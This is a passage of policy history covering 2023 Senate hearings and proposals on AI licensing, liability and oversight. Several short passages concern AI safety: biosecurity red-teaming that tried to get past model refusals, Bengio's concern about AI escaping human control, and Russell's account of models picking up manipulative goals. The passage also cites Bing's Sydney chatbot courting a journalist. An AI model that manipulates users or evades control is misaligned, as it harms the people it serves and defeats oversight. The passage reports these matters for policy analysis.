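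One of Marcus's examples fits his scheme badly. He said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that someone built within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT. It let a model write code and use the internet with less human involvement, which he saw as a cybersecurity risk. Auto-GPT could be dangerous without an audience of 100 million, and it had no large company to submit a safety case for it. Marcus still wanted an outside agency to check such software before release, so audience size could not have been the only test.

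### Montgomery's case for regulating uses

Montgomery argued that Congress should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called "precision regulation." She compared AI to a wrench, which can help to assemble a desk or build an airplane (*Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, 2023). Nobody regulates the wrench, but airplanes have stricter rules than desks because of what people use them for.

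Montgomery's plan would set different rules for different risks, with much lighter requirements for a chatbot that recommended restaurants than for a system that helped decide who got a loan, a home or a job. Congress would have to define the high-risk uses clearly so that companies knew which rules applied to them. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and developers would have to disclose technical information about their models and training data. For the riskiest uses, companies would also have to assess the effects of their systems, test for bias, attest to the results and keep testing after deployment. She cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, as a similar approach.

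The government could start on this with existing laws and regulators. Montgomery pointed out that a lender or employer that discriminated by relying on an AI tool was already responsible for the decision.

The plan is harder to apply to a model that can do almost anything. Hirono noted that a person could ask the same tool for a joke or for something resembling election fraud, and she didn't see how rules about use could separate the two. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and the tweet sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. A law on the use of AI in elections could punish someone who posted the tweet to mislead voters. The law would need further provisions to set out what OpenAI had to do beforehand, since the company had sold a general writing tool and could not foresee every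 request.

In her written testimony, Montgomery described precision regulation as covering any application of AI, including unforeseen ones. A general duty to avoid harm does cover them, but a list of high-risk uses covers a new use only after somebody adds it.

Montgomery had her most difficult exchange with Graham, who could not understand how IBM could call AI transformative and oppose an agency to oversee it. When he asked whether companies should need a license, she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes." Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, and she said "absolutely." A week later she took a firmer line in an op-ed in The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She argued that an AI agency would take years to create and would know nothing about industries such as railroads, whereas the railroad regulator only had to learn about AI.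 She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency" and charter a center of experts, without regulatory powers, to advise them all. At the hearing, Coons had objected that existing agencies lacked money and legal authority. Montgomery had agreed, and the op-ed proposed giving those agencies more resources.

In her written answers of 5 June, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) listed federal preemption of state laws on similar concerns among the measures IBM supported. IBM wanted preemption, which would matter more later, to come together with new federal rules.

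### Hawley's alternative: the right to sue

Hawley distrusted the idea of an agency. He said agencies usually come under the control of the interests they are supposed to regulate, and he thought this had been happening in the United States for a century. He suggested lawsuits instead, asking, "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

Hawley proposed a federal private right of action, which would let people harmed by generative AI sue companies on their own behalf, including through class actions. Someone who had received false medical or election information, for example, could present evidence of the harm in court. He expected the threat of a lawsuit to change companies' behavior before most cases reached a judge, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

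Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI, though he agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus said the plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy, and that lawsuits could take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it was. Marcus also doubted that existing law could deal with mass-produced misinformation. If a foreign government produced billions of false statements, the damage might be enormous even if no single voter could show which one had harmed them.

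Hawley's plan would therefore have worked best where there was an identifiable victim, such as the bullied child in Graham's example. It would have done less for elections, one of his own chief worries. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), featured election integrity and company liability in its headline. But the plan would not have required Congress to define a frontier model or staff a new agency with scientists, and it gave Republicans who disliked new federal agencies a way to support strict rules for AI companies.

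IBM's position on lawsuits changed, or at least became clearer, after the hearing. Montgomery testified that IBM had long supported a standard of reasonable care. When Blumenthal suggested that this fit with a private right of action, she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Less than three weeks later, she wrote that IBM wanted the rules enforced by regulators "rather than through a private right of action." She also thought that courts could settle most questions of liability under existing common law.

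Altman and Marcus both wanted a new liability framework. Altman wanted to divide responsibility among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users, according to what each could control. He warned that companies facing very strict liability might censor their products heavily, but accepted that under very lax rules they could profit while society bore the harm. He did not say how strict Congress should make the rules.

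### A threshold of computing power or of capability

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any licensing bill would need a section defining what it covered, and he invited Altman to "take a stab at it."

Altman said the easiest way to decide which models needed a license would be to set a threshold for the amount of computing power that went into them. The threshold would have to change over time, and might have to come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to define. He wanted either version to leave room for startups, individual researchers and open-source projects.

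A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so a regulator can require a license before training and later check the estimate against data center records. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and the relationship between them changes. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power, well below a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover that model, but might also cover smaller developers whom Altman wanted to exempt. If Congress wrote the number into law, changing it would require another act of Congress unless the law let an agency revise it.

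Ossoff then asked which capabilities should count. Altman wanted to reply later, after more thought, but when pressed he offered two: the ability to persuade or manipulate people, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. The biological threshold fits the danger closely. However, if a company tested only the finished model, it would learn that it had needed a license to develop the model after it had already done so. To require a license earlier, an agency would have to rely on forecasts or on tests during training.

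The persuasion threshold had a different problem, because it might already have covered GPT-4. Altman had told Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. Marcus had cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which people's views changed after they used opinionated language models. If the law covered any ability to influence beliefs, many existing chatbots would need licenses, an outcome Altman had said he didn't want. A workable law would have to specify how much persuasive ability required a license and how to measure it.

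Congress could have combined the two approaches, using computing power to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which needed strict rules. Altman did not suggest this at the hearing, and in his written answers in June he still listed how to define the covered models precisely as an open question. Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only its harmful use, and Altman wanted limits on both.

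### The exchange on the pause letter

Hawley raised the pause letter in a second round of questions near the end. He had been keeping a list of AI's possible harms, including lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation and damage to elections. He described the letter as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development, and asked whether they were right.

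Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that it covered only systems beyond GPT-4 and supported more research on making AI safe. But Marcus had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally," and wasn't sure that anyone needed to stop training a successor to GPT-4, which was the letter's central request. He preferred to delay deployment at the scale of 100 million people until companies had made good safety cases.

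Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he thought the letter framed the problem wrongly. He wanted audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He thought a six-month pause would only raise the question of whether to pause for another six. The letter proposed that the labs spend the pause on safety protocols, but it gave no way to tell whether they had finished. Altman expected that OpenAI would someday have to pause because it had found something it didn't understand, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training a new model.

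Montgomery said she was "not sure how practical it is to pause," and wanted companies to use the time to work on ethics and safety. Hawley asked whether a pause wouldn't help them do that. His question was the most sympathetic remark about a pause from any senator that day, though he didn't endorse one.

Blumenthal and Booker rejected a pause. Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world would not wait and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Booker said there would be no pause because no institution could enforce one. Marcus agreed that it was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to call attention to the seriousness of the problems. In response to Blumenthal's point about foreign competition, he said the United States needed research to keep up with its rivals, but companies could release a product to a million or ten million people first and find its faults before a hundred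 million were using it.

By the end of the hearing, no one in the room clearly supported the letter's call for a pause, though several of its other measures had support. All three witnesses wanted more disclosure and some kind of outside scrutiny or testing, and two wanted an agency. It is difficult to credit the letter with this. Senators had discussed licensing and an agency at length before anyone mentioned the letter, and they mostly attributed their interest to ChatGPT and their regrets about social media. The letter may have helped draw attention to the hearing, and Blumenthal put a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute in the record, but the record doesn't show that senators were working from the letter's list.

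### Senators' doubts about themselves

Several senators doubted that Congress could do what the witnesses asked. After hearing how large the risks might be, Durbin was not sure lawmakers would respond quickly or with enough expertise. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI, and that this might not stop them from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and damaging the technology.

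After serving in both chambers, Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology, and he considered this the best argument for an agency. Congress had created independent commissions when railroads abused farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. Welch and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, were about to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission. Under such a law, Congress would set the agency's purpose once, and experts would then update the detailed rules.

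Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, wasn't convinced that a new agency would solve the problem. Congress could create ten agencies, he said, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. Yet he acknowledged in his closing remarks that Congress's slowness might be a reason to create an agency.

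Even Welch's solution, a new agency, required a slow Congress to pass a major law first. The senators most willing to pass one also had limited influence over what the subcommittee wrote. The law firm Pillsbury reported that members had openly supported a new agency and named Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker, who all sat on the full committee but not the subcommittee. Of the subcommittee's leaders, Blumenthal stressed how agencies fail and Hawley preferred lawsuits.

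### Praise, and the suspicion of a moat

The press gave a lot of attention to the companies' willingness to accept rules. GeekWire (2023) described a marked contrast between Altman and earlier technology leaders. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) reported that senators had received a "green light" to regulate, but that OpenAI and IBM disagreed about whether to create an agency. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presented the hearing as evidence of consensus on guardrails. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, said in a CNAS publication (2023) that the hearing had again shown the need for useful regulation that drew on the lessons of social media.

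When Blumenthal asked whether transparency, accountability and limits on use were a good place to start, all three witnesses said yes. They agreed less as soon as senators asked who would enforce the rules and which models the rules would cover. Axios (2023) was more skeptical than most outlets, observing that the companies said they wanted smart regulation while their product and business teams were "all moving as fast as they can." It expected lawmakers to abandon any goodwill toward Altman if their constituents started losing jobs.

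Altman made a good impression. He told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. Marcus, who had accused OpenAI of drifting from its mission and becoming largely beholden to Microsoft, said it was obvious from sitting next to Altman that his fears were sincere.

Even if Altman was sincere, licensing could suit OpenAI, and his proposal exposed the company to the charge that it wanted government help in keeping rivals out. When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus warned of "regulatory capture," in which the government would appear to act, little would change, and only big companies could manage the heavy paperwork. His warning was general, and he did not accuse Altman of planning this. Blumenthal also worried about rules that "enable the big guys to get bigger."

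Altman had raised much the same problem moments before Marcus did. He said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that the government should not impose burdens that OpenAI could bear but a smaller company couldn't. This largely answers the charge for small-scale researchers and for startups that build on existing models, but it is less help to a startup that hopes to overtake OpenAI. That startup would eventually cross the threshold and need permission under a set of safety standards. OpenAI may have helped to write those standards, since Altman told Hawley he wanted to build on the ones his company had used for GPT-4.

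However, training the largest models was already so expensive that, as Altman told Booker, only a small number of companies would be able to afford it. Licensing would not have reduced competition by much if a license cost little compared with a training run and the agency decided quickly. A slow or unpredictable agency could have reduced it more, but Altman's outline wasn't detailed enough to show which kind he had in mind. He also saw some benefit in having few companies at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch. That is a reasonable point about safety, but it also suited OpenAI, which was already at the frontier.

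Blumenthal was familiar with industries that welcomed regulation in general and then opposed every actual rule, but he told the witnesses that their willingness to take part seemed "genuine and authentic." By May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Altman wanted regulation that "does not slow us down." That change fits poorly with the idea that he had been counting on licenses to keep rivals out, but it doesn't show how committed he was to licensing in 2023. His testimony did give other lawmakers something to hold him to. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, two Massachusetts Democrats, later wrote to him quoting his 2023 support for internal and external testing before release.

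## From testimony to a licensing proposal, July to December 2023

On 25 July 2023 the Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the scientists the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the pause letter. Blumenthal wanted to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws." The Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists five senators present, down from 13 in May, though Blumenthal said many members were still flying back to Washington.

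In their spoken testimony, neither Bengio nor Russell asked for a pause. Like Amodei, they wanted Congress to make companies test their most powerful models and let outsiders check the results.

### Amodei on biological weapons

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. He said bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy were already happening, and AI systems acting on their own might someday threaten humanity. He spent most of his opening statement on the period in between, when models would be good enough at science to help people do serious harm.

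His main example was biological weapons. Some steps in making them require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in a textbook, and the need for this rare expertise has helped prevent attacks. Anthropic had spent six months studying whether AI could supply it. The company's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts, who questioned its model and tried to get around the model's refusals. They used a private version without the public version's monitoring. They found that the best models could sometimes provide accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level.

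Amodei told the senators that existing models could fill in some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, models would fill in all of them within two to three years, enabling many more people to carry out a large-scale attack. He asked Congress to have rules in place by 2025 or 2026, though he thought there was some chance that the danger would arrive in 2024.

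The senators had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic considered the details sensitive and had shared them only with officials and other companies. The forecast also depended on a simple extrapolation. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* provided a partial check by describing a small controlled study of novices attempting tasks related to weapons. Those with access to Anthropic's latest model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The models were improving in the direction Amodei had predicted, and the earliest date in his two-to-three-year range was still four months away.

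Amodei made three recommendations:

- secure the supply chain for AI, from the machines that make chips to the servers that store finished models, so that adversaries could not buy or steal the technology
- require new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts and government national security staff
- pay for research into testing itself, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a proposed national computing resource for researchers

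The second depended on the third. Amodei said that it was hard for a company to find all of a model's bad behavior without first releasing the model widely, which was what created the risk. Without better measurement, he said, any licensing system would be "a rubber stamp." Blumenthal mentioned that another company had reportedly used graduate students for the kind of biological testing that Anthropic had given to leading specialists, and asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed great expertise, but cared more that regulators could replace a test that they found didn't work. He expected some dangerous models to pass, perhaps repeatedly, so he also wanted a way to recall them.

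### Bengio and Russell on control

Bengio said that he and many other leading researchers had until recently thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take anywhere from a few years to a few decades. He worried about a period as short as five years because society would need longer to prepare.

He wanted governments to license the people and organizations working on powerful AI, and to spend at least as much on safety as the world was spending on making AI more capable. His most unusual proposal was to research defenses against "rogue" AI, meaning systems that had escaped human control or that criminals had built illegally. These defenses would probably use AI themselves. He thought they were needed because some risk would remain even with good regulation. By his own calculations, such regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely,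 but he did not explain the figure to the senators, so it shows little more than how much he expected from regulation.

Bengio thought several secure, nonprofit laboratories in allied countries should do this work under joint supervision. If a single country controlled the most powerful defensive AI and then stopped being a democracy, the others would have no protection from it. He warned that the laboratories would have to be careful not to create the systems they were supposed to guard against.

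Russell had spent a decade studying how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. The classic danger is a machine that pursues the wrong objective very effectively. His example was social media software, which companies designed to maximize clicks and which, in his view, learned to do so by manipulating users. Language models had a further problem, because their developers didn't know what objectives the models had. Russell explained in his written testimony (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023) that a model learns to imitate human writing, and that people write to persuade, sell or win affection, so the model may pick up those goals too. He thought this might be why Microsoft's Sydney chatbot had spent pages declaring its love to a journalist.

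Russell's long-term answer was mathematical proof that a system was safe. He pointed to nuclear power, where he believed regulators used to accept a design if its builders could show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard had since risen to once in 10 million years as engineers came to understand reactors better, and nobody understood language models nearly as well.

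In the meantime, Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke rules, which might prohibit anything from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build a biological weapon. A company could sell the system again only after showing that the system would never repeat the offense. He did not think any agency could match the industry's spending, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month. The threat of a recall would give companies a reason to spend some of that money on understanding their own products.

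Russell's rule was potentially much harsher than the pause letter, which would have left existing products on sale. Chatbots in 2023 regularly invented facts, including about real people, and no developer could guarantee that its chatbot would never do so again. A regulator who applied the rule literally could have forced every chatbot off the market. Russell anticipated the complaint that language models had no notion of truth and that developers couldn't prevent such behavior, and he called it "no excuse."

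### An agency, but no pause

In May Blumenthal had warned that AI companies would outmaneuver a new agency without enough money and expertise. He opened the July hearing by saying he had concluded that "we need some kind of regulatory agency." He wanted it to write rules and also fund research into countermeasures, as Bengio proposed.

Russell and Bengio both supported creating a new agency. Bengio argued that Congress couldn't write every necessary protection into a law because nobody knew what rules AI would need in one, two or three years. He also thought the United States needed a single body to deal with other governments. Amodei had no preference between a new agency and more powers for existing ones, provided that Congress acted quickly.

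Blumenthal still worried that companies might capture their regulator. He wanted to add Hawley's private right of action so that people could sue even if the agency did nothing. He asked the witnesses to endorse the idea and noted for the record that they were nodding. They nodded again when he proposed requiring companies to report serious failures, as airlines do.

Blumenthal was as doubtful about a pause as he had been in May. He told those who wanted one, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI development to a gold rush with too few law enforcers. *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), a Future of Life Institute statement issued on the day of the hearing, still asked for the legal and technical means to impose an immediate pause. That was the first of its five requests. The others included registration, audits and licenses, which the institute would ask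 for again when the letter's six months ran out. The institute and Blumenthal now agreed on much of what Congress should do, apart from the pause.

Two senators doubted that Congress would do any of it. Hawley said that in his time in the Senate he had heard plenty of talk about large technology companies but seen "absolutely zero movement" toward bringing meaningful legislation to the floor. He asked whether both parties' leaders would be willing to act. Klobuchar was pleased that the work had been bipartisan so far, but warned that without quick action "we could decay into not just partisanship but inaction."

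### The five pillars

On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act, a five-part outline of about 500 words. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces it in full as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

**Licensing.** Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality and use of its data, and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would monitor AI's effects on the economy, including jobs. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder for staff to move between the regulator and the industry. The senators, both former state attorneys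 general, also wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law.

**Liability.** The oversight body could act against companies whose AI violated people's privacy or civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm, and victims could sue. Congress would make clear that Section 230 did not protect AI. It would also ban some uses, including sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

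**National security.** The government would use export controls and sanctions to stop advanced AI models and chips from reaching China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that grossly violate human rights.

Under the proposal's transparency rules, developers would have to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety. They would also have to give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and companies would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious failures.

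**Consumers and children.** A company that used AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and let them ask for a human review. People would control how AI systems used their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal combined ideas that had competed in May: Altman's license for general-purpose models, Montgomery's concern with high-risk uses, and Hawley's call for lawsuits. Altman had wanted licenses only for future models, but the senators named OpenAI's main product as one that would need a license. They did not mention the preemption of state law that IBM wanted, and proposed giving state officials a role.

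### A GPT-4-class developer under the framework

If Congress had passed the framework, a company that wanted to release a new model about as capable as GPT-4 would first have had to register with the oversight body and describe the model. It would also have had to show that it had working programs for managing risk, testing and handling data, which the oversight body might have audited. Before the launch, the company would have had to write plain disclosures for users and for businesses building on the model, give researchers access, and add watermarking if the model could produce deepfakes. After the launch, it would have had to report serious failures to a public database. Anyone harmed by the model could have sued, and the company could not have used Section 230 as a defense. It also could not have transferred the model to a customer in China.

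The company's lawyers would still have had many questions, the most basic being which models the law covered. The senators named GPT-4 as an example but set no threshold for computing power and gave no list of dangerous abilities. In 2023 only a few companies could build a model at GPT-4's level. If building one became cheap, a law covering every model at that level might have applied to thousands of developers, while a law covering only the most capable models then available would have left most of them out.

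The framework also made a license depend on having a testing program, without stating what result a model had to achieve. Amodei had asked for tests that a model must pass. Under a weak version, a company might have found that its model gave useful help with biological weapons, recorded the result and still received a license. A stronger version would have let the regulator refuse. The senators didn't specify which they wanted, or whether the regulator could revoke a license or order a recall.

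The outline also left unclear whether a company would need its license before training, before release or before its first sale, though it required testing before deployment. It did not cover models already on the market or those that developers gave away. It left open how to divide liability between a developer and a business using its model, and whether a victim would have to prove negligence.

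CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license AI developers properly. Senator Richard Blumenthal probably would not have disputed this. His office called the framework's principles "a solid starting point," and he said he and Hawley had circulated the framework to attract comment and had "no pride of authorship."

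### Who would need a license

The subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on 12 September, four days after the announcement. The witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for training large models; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists seven senators.

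Smith supported the framework almost without reservation. He wanted licenses for the most advanced models and high-risk uses, an independent agency, and an emergency shutoff for any AI that controlled the electrical grid or the water supply. He thought existing agencies should still have a role alongside the new one. The FDA, for example, should keep approving drugs but would need to learn how to assess the AI involved. His only suggestion was that the senators add more about how governments could use AI to improve their services.

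Ossoff returned to the problem he had raised with Altman in May, that a law must define what it regulates. He asked whether the license should cover whichever models were the most powerful at a given time, or every model above a fixed level of ability. Smith called this one of the critical questions and did not have an answer. He said models like GPT-4, which might do 10,000 things well, were fairly easy to regulate because so few existed. But a university researcher might use much less data and computing power to build a small open-source model that did only four things well, one of which might be helping someone create a virus that could spread around the world. A rule broad enough to cover that model, which a rule based on size would miss, might require licenses from many researchers whose work was harmless.

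Ossoff then asked who would hold the license, which could be the company that trained a model, the company that sold access to it, or every business that used it. Smith said that in most cases it should be a license to deploy. He compared OpenAI to Boeing, which must get a new airplane certified before United Airlines can fly it. Developers might also have to notify the regulator when a large training run began and ended.

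His comparison makes the division of responsibility clear, but it depends on the regulator knowing how to inspect the airplane. In July, Amodei had also compared AI to aviation, but to aviation only a few years after the invention of flight, when people had little idea which of the big machines would crash. A license to deploy would also do little about accidents, theft or dangerous internal use before launch.

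### Open models and foreign developers

Dally thought licensing might make sense for AI in high-risk sectors, but he doubted the government could control who created models. Researchers had published the algorithms, and many models were already free to download. Even a very large model would fit on a big USB drive. If American rules were too strict, he said, people would create models in another country. Like Montgomery in May, he wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI instead.

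Dally also dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. He said AI was a computer program that produced an output, and that people could prevent damage by placing a human between the output and anything dangerous. Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true." Dally's safeguard depends on everyone choosing to use it, but Bengio and Amodei were worried about people who would use a model to cause harm on purpose and so would not add a human check.

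The July witnesses had been more worried than Dally about open models. Amodei said that a company running a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change how the model behaves, but can do none of these things once it has released the model for download. He valued open-source software in general and thought the open models available in 2023 carried limited risks, but he believed much larger open releases would be very dangerous. Bengio advised governments to stop companies from releasing more large trained models, which was feasible as long as only a few companies could make them. Russell wanted to hold the developers liable. He compared them to a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place, and said nobody would excuse the company when a customer built a bomb.

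Dally worried instead that a few powerful firms would end up with all the best tools. Smith partly shared this concern and warned against making licenses so hard to get that only big companies could have them. Restricting open models would make that concentration worse, but leaving them alone would apply the strictest rules to the developers who were easiest to supervise.

Ossoff asked how the government could know who was loading a small but dangerous model onto an offline computer. Hartzog said it couldn't, and that trying to track every model would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale. Smith pointed to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Criminals still launder money, but he thought the rules had done a lot of good. Cloud companies could likewise check who was renting their computers. That would help identify anyone who needed a large data center,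 but not someone using the offline computer Ossoff described.

Dally and Smith also disagreed over the framework's third pillar. Dally warned that if foreign customers could not buy American chips, they would buy others, programmers would write their software for those, and the United States would lose its lead. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument. Smith said that a company or a country should have clear principles about how others used its technology, even if it lost some sales.

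### Hartzog's half measures

Hartzog's objection to the framework was the opposite of Dally's. He thought most AI policy so far consisted of "half measures," which he defined as steps that are necessary but not sufficient, and that give people the illusion of having done enough. His examples included transparency, efforts to reduce bias, ethical principles, audits, assessments and certifications. In his view, companies could comply with all of these on paper and keep making money in the same harmful ways, and even a perfectly unbiased system might only give powerful people a better tool for manipulating everyone equally.

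He wanted Congress to regulate how companies designed AI, impose duties of loyalty and care on them, and ban some systems, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places.

Much of the framework fits Hartzog's description of a half measure. A license that depended on programs and audits might have produced the box-checking he described. The liability provisions were closer to what he wanted, and he praised the senators for using many different tools. But their framework would have required companies to get a license for facial recognition in high-risk situations, and he did not believe a license could make some kinds of facial recognition safe.

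Hirono was not sure what a full measure would be for a technology that anyone could use for almost anything, and she worried about unintended consequences. Smith said everyone could agree that half measures weren't good enough once they had defined the term. Hawley soon asked him for something more specific.

Children could use Microsoft's Bing chatbot from the age of 13, and Hawley asked Smith to commit to a higher limit and a reliable way to verify ages. Smith declined, describing a South Korean plan for AI tutors and saying he didn't want to prevent an eighth grader from getting help with algebra. Hawley answered that Microsoft's chatbot had tried to break up a journalist's marriage, and that he did not want children to be its "guinea pig." Smith said Microsoft had fixed that problem within a day. He added that he wasn't asking for trust, because that was the purpose of a licensing obligation,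 and Hawley replied that no such obligation existed yet.

Microsoft supported the framework but not the first concrete rule proposed by one of the framework's sponsors, an age limit. Smith had a reasonable argument about the benefits to students, but any bill based on the framework would have contained dozens of equally specific rules, and companies could have found reasonable arguments against many of them.

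### The bill that did not follow

Blumenthal told the September hearing that "there will be regulation" and that the only questions were how soon and what kind. He hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that he had told a Connecticut news outlet he wanted a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by then.

The two senators do not appear to have introduced a bill based on the framework in 2023. AGORA's copy of the framework, made in September 2024, still lists it as a proposal that had not been enacted or finalized. Without a bill, no committee could hold a markup, and senators never had to say whether they would vote for licensing.

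Kennedy had predicted something like this. He told the September hearing that most senators knew only that AI might greatly improve people's lives if it did not make them worse first. He said "we're not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose. He expected Congress to take "baby steps." He and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had proposed one, a bill that would give people the right to know when AI had generated content and who owned the system. Witnesses saw difficulties even with that. Hartzog thought the right to know should depend on the context, and Smith raised the case of people who used AI to help write a first draft.

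Blumenthal planned to hold more hearings and build a coalition by educating his colleagues. That might have brought in more supporters, but it would not have answered Ossoff's questions. Somebody still had to choose a threshold, decide who needed a license and say what would happen to open models. Every choice would have given some companies or researchers a reason to object.

### Section 230 on the Senate floor

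One piece of the framework already existed as a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), which Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced on 14 June. According to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, the bill would clarify that Section 230 did not apply to claims based on generative AI. It created no agency or license, and a person who believed a chatbot had harmed them would still have had to win in court.

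The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, so Hawley and Blumenthal could not rely on their own subcommittee to advance it. ProPublica's bill tracker page, *S.1993*, lists no action after the day they introduced it.

On 13 December, during debate on the annual defense bill, Hawley asked for unanimous consent to take S. 1993 away from the committee and pass it immediately. The exchange is in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). Hawley described a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. He said that parents could sue a company that put asbestos in baby powder and should have the same power against AI companies. He also recalled asking technology companies at Judiciary Committee hearings whether Section 230 protected their AI, and said that all of them had answered no, in which case the bill would not take away any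 protection they claimed to have.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, which stopped the bill. He gave two kinds of reasons, the first procedural. The committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony about its effects or held a markup, although it had approved 22 other bills. Cruz contrasted this with a 2017 bill that removed Section 230 protection from websites profiting from sex trafficking. That bill had gone through extensive committee debate, gained 70 cosponsors and passed the Senate with two votes against.

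Another reason was that he wanted to keep America's lead over China in AI investment. Investors had put $38 billion into American AI startups that year, he said, over 14 times the investment in Chinese ones. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he feared that simply repealing large parts of it would lead to more censorship. He wanted to use it as an incentive instead, by taking its protection away from companies that censored speech.

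Hawley asked Cruz about a comment he remembered him making at a Judiciary hearing, that the best way to deal with large technology companies might be to let people sue them. Cruz said he was still open to that if Congress did it in a targeted way, but that "unleashing trial lawyers" on every technology company over AI was not prudent. Hawley replied that he wanted AI companies to have the same liability as any other American company.

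Like Cruz, a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the technology industry's Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and it wrote to Senate leaders that week. According to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), the coalition argued that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation.

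The bill's wording gave them some grounds for concern. According to Tech Policy Press's summary, a company would lose its protection if the conduct behind a lawsuit involved "the use or provision" of generative AI. That clearly covers a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice. Read broadly, it might also cover a social network where a user posts a defamatory message polished with an AI writing tool, even if the network had nothing to do with the tool. Cruz's procedural complaint had some substance, because a committee could have narrowed the language at a markup.

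Techdirt's scathing article on the bill, *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, reported rumors of earlier attempts to pass it quickly and expressed surprise that the senator who blocked it was Cruz, who had often attacked technology companies himself. Cruz objected partly out of concern for American leadership in AI, even though Hawley's preference for lawsuits over a new agency might have been expected to win over other Republicans. A single objection does not show how the other 98 senators would have voted, and Cruz offered to work with Hawley on a different version.

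At another hearing of the subcommittee the following April, Hawley criticized Senate leaders for failing to bring AI legislation to the floor (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections*, 2024). By then he was asking for action on election deepfakes and for a right to sue over sexual deepfakes.

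## The Senate leaders' forums and the bills that stalled in 2024

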